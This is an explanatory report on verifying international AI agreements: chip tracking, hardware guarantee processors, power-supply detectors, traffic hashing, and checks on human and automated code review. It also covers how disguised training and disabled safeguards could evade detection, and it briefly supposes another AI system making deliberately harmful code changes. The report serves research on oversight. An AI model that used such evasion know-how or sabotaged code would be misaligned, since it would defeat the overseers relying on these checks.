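In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) start by locating the chips. Inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Later, chips could prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the time a reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings, because few companies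 make the chips.

Inspectors could then try to rule out a large training run by accounting for the chips' time. A site with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If inspectors confirm the declared work for 97% of them, 648,000 remain unexplained, equivalent to 300 chips running the whole time. This rules out any undeclared training run at the site that needs more than 648,000 chip-hours. But developers can spread training over several sites, so inspectors have to add up the unexplained hours at all of them.

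The verifier could confirm the declared work by re-running a sample of it in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, but no such data centre exists yet.

Limiting the connections between groups of chips would reveal less, because a verifier would need only data about the chips' communication, not its content. For example, a group of 128 chips could communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. They could still send text to customers, but they could not efficiently join a large training run, which has to exchange far more data. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits distinguished training from inference (the ordinary use of a finished model). It also reports that the hardware company Amodo built a prototype of the limiter.

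Scher and Thiergart also suggest using a trusted execution environment so that one country could trust the results of another's safety tests. This is a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's data hidden from the other. The verifier would check that the tested model was the one the developer had trained or deployed. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that using such environments to check AI workloads for regulators still requires research and development. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state.

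They estimate that most of the methods they discuss need years of work. They remain hopeful because physical access can often make up for missing technology, so a government willing to let inspectors in would not have to wait for better chips.

### A second processor beside each chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would attach a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, inside an enclosure designed to disable the device if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record what the chip does, compare this with the declared work, and control which other chips it can connect to.

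The United States and China would each distrust a processor designed by the other. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. This might, for example, raise the extra cost of security from 5% to 10%. The two sides could also design the enclosure together and justify every choice to each other.

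An international body would oversee production, keep a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, and test a random sample of finished devices. If it tested one device in 1,000 and 1,000 devices were compromised, it would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of them. The chance would be 95% with 3,000 compromised devices, but only about 10% with 100. Sampling is therefore a good defence against fraud on the scale that frontier training needs, but not against a few compromised devices, which Aarne and Petrie say could be enough to break rules on how people use a model.

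Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Rival governments could take longer to trust it, because they would also have to examine the design and the factories.

### The inspected data centres of Plan A

Plan A, the scenario by the AI Futures Project, relies more on inspectors than on special chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how it would work. (The blog's author contributed some of the scenario's text and has recommended grants for groups developing the technology.) The United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would then use sales records and the locations of large data centres to find existing chips, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres called "whitesites". Each country's auditors would inspect the other's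 sites and check the monitoring equipment for tampering.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The figure of 98.5% looks optimistic given recent smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025 (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's AI computing power. Under Plan A, China would help with the search, and smuggled chips may be in well-known data centres. But the American government could not rely on sales records alone, and the uncertainty about smuggling is much larger than 1.5% of China's total computing power.

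| Proposal | Declared | Measured | Who checks | Protection of secrets | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers | Models, data, code and chip use | Chip logs, network traffic, power; accounts from staff | States, using devices that both sides have vetted | Confidential analysis; small projects exempt | Interviews and tips soon; devices need research |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chip locations and workloads | Chip counts, re-run samples, data flows, test results | Inspectors from other countries | Trusted data centres; sealed test environments | Inspections now; most other methods in years |
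| FlexHEGs | Relevant chips, factories and data centres | Each chip's activity | An international body and its members | The processor reports only agreed facts | Simple version perhaps within two years |
| Plan A | All AI computing power | Chip counts and activity at licensed sites | American and Chinese auditors | Limited, since research becomes transparent | One to two years for the technology |

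### What tests and designs from 2026 add

The most detailed recent test used a single chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of electric current. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted use, which included a model serving users and an idle chip. The detector flagged anything that looked different, so it did not need examples of forbidden training.

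The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Kimpson also summarizes two earlier studies from 2026, which trained their detectors on examples of both permitted and forbidden work. The detectors identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but their detection rates fell as low as 48% and 43% for some disguised training they had not seen before. One study restored its rate to at least 98% by adding another test.

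A rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours would be too high for a large data centre. With 10,000 chips and a separate detector on each, it would mean more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore alarms unless many detectors went off together, as they should during a large training run, but Kimpson did not test this. The chip was idle for all but about half an hour of those 8.8 hours, so the false alarm rate during ordinary service could be quite different. His model was also tiny by frontier standards, and a real company runs many more kinds of work than he tested.

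An alarm in Kimpson's system means only that the chip is doing something its operator did not declare. The alarm went off almost constantly during harmless computing unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation.

The detector can also fail without any sign of trouble. With one unsuitable set of reference recordings, it missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms during permitted work. A lack of alarms is therefore poor evidence that nothing is wrong. Kimpson recommends that verifiers control how the recordings are made and regularly run forbidden work themselves to test whether the detector flags it.

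Another approach records what enters and leaves a data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose the following procedure:

1. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world passes through a gateway.
2. The gateway calculates a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that changes if the record changes but does not reveal its content. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the records.
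3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching records to a secure facility.
4. The facility checks the records against the hashes and re-runs the work, without showing the records to the verifier.

The operator can monitor the line to the verifier and confirm that it carries only hashes. Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other.

Random checks scale well because the number needed does not depend on total traffic. If an operator has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. If it has misreported only 0.01%, the chance falls to 27%.

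Checking individual records also reveals more than checking totals. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that overall figures, such as the share of computing used for training, are weak evidence of whether a developer is secretly breaking an agreement. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that could link each use of a model to a particular chip and time, and so confirm that a data centre runs only approved models.

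Cankaya and colleagues think a few engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. The gateway would make it hard to get the results of a secret computation out of the data centre, but it would not stop the computation itself. The procedure also needs guards to prevent other connections, and a facility that can reproduce AI computations precisely enough to compare them.

### From computing sites to human review

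Most of these methods verify how much computing a developer does and what kind. The parties to an agreement on oversight would also need to know how carefully the developer checks its systems, which is harder to see.

| What a rival wants to know | Main evidence | What verification can show | Weakened oversight it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether large computing sites exist | Satellite images, chip records, inspections | Large sites well; scattered or smuggled chips less well | None directly |
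| How large the training runs are | Chip counts, power sensors, connection limits, re-run samples | Fairly well at known sites, once the devices mature | Training beyond a limit that safety rules set |
| Which model is in use | Hashes of traffic, re-run samples | Whether it is an approved model; so far mostly in designs and prototypes | Less-constrained systems |
| Whether the developer ran the required tests | Sealed test environments, computing records | That a test ran on the right model, and its result; not whether the test was hard enough | Skipped tests, but not every cut in safety margins |
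| How well people review the AI's work | Work records, interviews, audits with planted errors | Very little by physical means | Reduced human review |

Checks on which model is in use could expose developers who run a system without its usual safeguards, one of the main ways to weaken oversight. The approved version would have to include the safeguards as well as the model. If a developer switched them off, re-running a recorded request with the approved version would give a different result wherever a safeguard should have intervened. Such cases may be rare, however, and random checks could miss them. If a safeguard intervenes in one request out of 10,000, a verifier that re-runs 3,200 random requests has only a 27% chance of including at least one such case. Internal agents also do much of their work without sending anything outside the data centre, so the verifier would need taps inside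 it too.

Verifying a safety test is simpler, because a test is a computation with a definite result. But running the test in a sealed environment does not show whether the questions were good or whether testers had enough time to find new problems. When OpenAI reduced testing from months to days, a verifier might still have confirmed that every required test had taken place.

Human review leaves almost no physical trace, whereas a training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. An engineer who studies a change for an hour leaves the same approval in the log as one who approves it unread, and the data centre's power use and network traffic look the same in either case.

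Work records can show when careful review has become implausible. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that human review had become a bottleneck. Suppose a reviewer has four hours a day for ten changes, or 24 minutes for each. If the number of changes grows eightfold with no additional reviewers, each change gets three minutes. An inspector could work this out without reading any code. The figures would not show whether three minutes was enough, since many changes are trivial and an automated reviewer may already have checked them.

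Private interviews could help inspectors interpret the records. Reviewers know whether managers encourage them to ask questions or to approve changes quickly. If their accounts are inconsistent, inspectors have a reason to look further.

Auditors could also plant harmless errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Suppose careful reviewers catch 80% of such errors. An audit plants 20 and fails a company that catches fewer than 12. A careful company would fail about 1% of the time. If its reviewers became so careless that they caught only 30%, it would fail more than 99% of the time. If they became only slightly less careful and caught 60%, it would fail about 40% of the time. This is still a good signal by the standards of the two-developer game, as long as reviewers do not know when an audit is taking place.

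Automated review may be easier to verify than human review. Anthropic uses Claude to check proposed changes to its code. A verifier could confirm that an approved version of Claude had examined every change, and could re-run a sample of the reviews. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The test did not measure whether the reviews would catch deliberately harmful changes made by another AI system. A developer that replaced people with AI reviewers could therefore make its oversight easier to verify but weaker.

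### Choosing rules that inspectors can check

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, proposes a way to avoid a similar problem in the United States. One of its options would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research. Because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. If a company used that share to improve its models, its rivals could copy the progress, so auditors would not have to judge the company's motives.

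Another option would bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research. This would give people more time to find a model's faults before it helped build the next one. Auditors would have to examine how employees used the models, but they could check a model's age much more easily than the quality of its supervision.

The same approach is limited when applied to human review. An agreement could require two named people to approve each important change and to spend a minimum amount of time reviewing it. Inspectors could check the names and times, but the company might meet these requirements without reviewing the changes carefully.

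Publishing research and opening data centres also have drawbacks. In Gan's model, a pause lasts only while monitoring costs less than the agreement is worth, and transparency adds the military disadvantage that Coe and Vaynman describe. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also slow innovation or concentrate information and power in a few hands. They suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any step that disables another country's chips. Preparing early could reduce some of these drawbacks. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China on AI to start developing verification measures.

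### How verification changes the game

| Method | Detection probability (q) | False-alarm probability (f) | Shared or private signal | Hidden period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and tracking chips | High for large known sites; lower for missing chips | Low if records are accurate | Shared, if inspections are joint | Until the next count |
| Power sensors | Very high on one chip; unknown at full scale | Uncertain with many chips | Shared, if both sides receive the readings | Seconds, plus the investigation |
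| Traffic hashes and random checks | High unless very few records are false | Low if re-running is exact | Shared, if both sides see the verdict | Until the next round of checks |
| Sealed safety tests | High for a skipped test or the wrong model | Low | Shared, if the result is public | Ends before release, if release requires the test |
| Interviews, tips and audits of review | Depends on staff and auditors | Moderate, since people can be mistaken | Private until an inspector reports | Often months |
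| National intelligence | Varies widely | Varies widely | Usually private | Unpredictable |

How a verifier reports its findings can matter as much as how many violations it detects. If an American agency learns from a spy that a Chinese company is training a forbidden model, it may be unable to prove this without exposing the spy. Without proof, any American response would look like an unprovoked breach. A joint inspection avoids this problem because both sides receive the same finding.

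Faster detection would help most with the secret lead in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm can race unseen until it releases its next AI system. A sensor could raise an alarm within seconds, but someone would still have to find out why it went off, and a company that disputed the finding could delay an inspection for weeks.

Verifying the speed of development could also protect oversight indirectly. Developers gain from cutting human review partly because they can advance faster, and a verified speed limit removes that advantage. Suppose the limit lowers a defector's gain from 1 to 0.2 in the two-developer game. With a discount factor of 0.9 and false alarms in 1% of periods, the gap between q and f for a shared signal then needs to be only about 0.012, instead of 0.06. Occasional leaks and audits might be enough to deter a company from cutting review, although cutting it would still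 save the reviewers' time and salaries.
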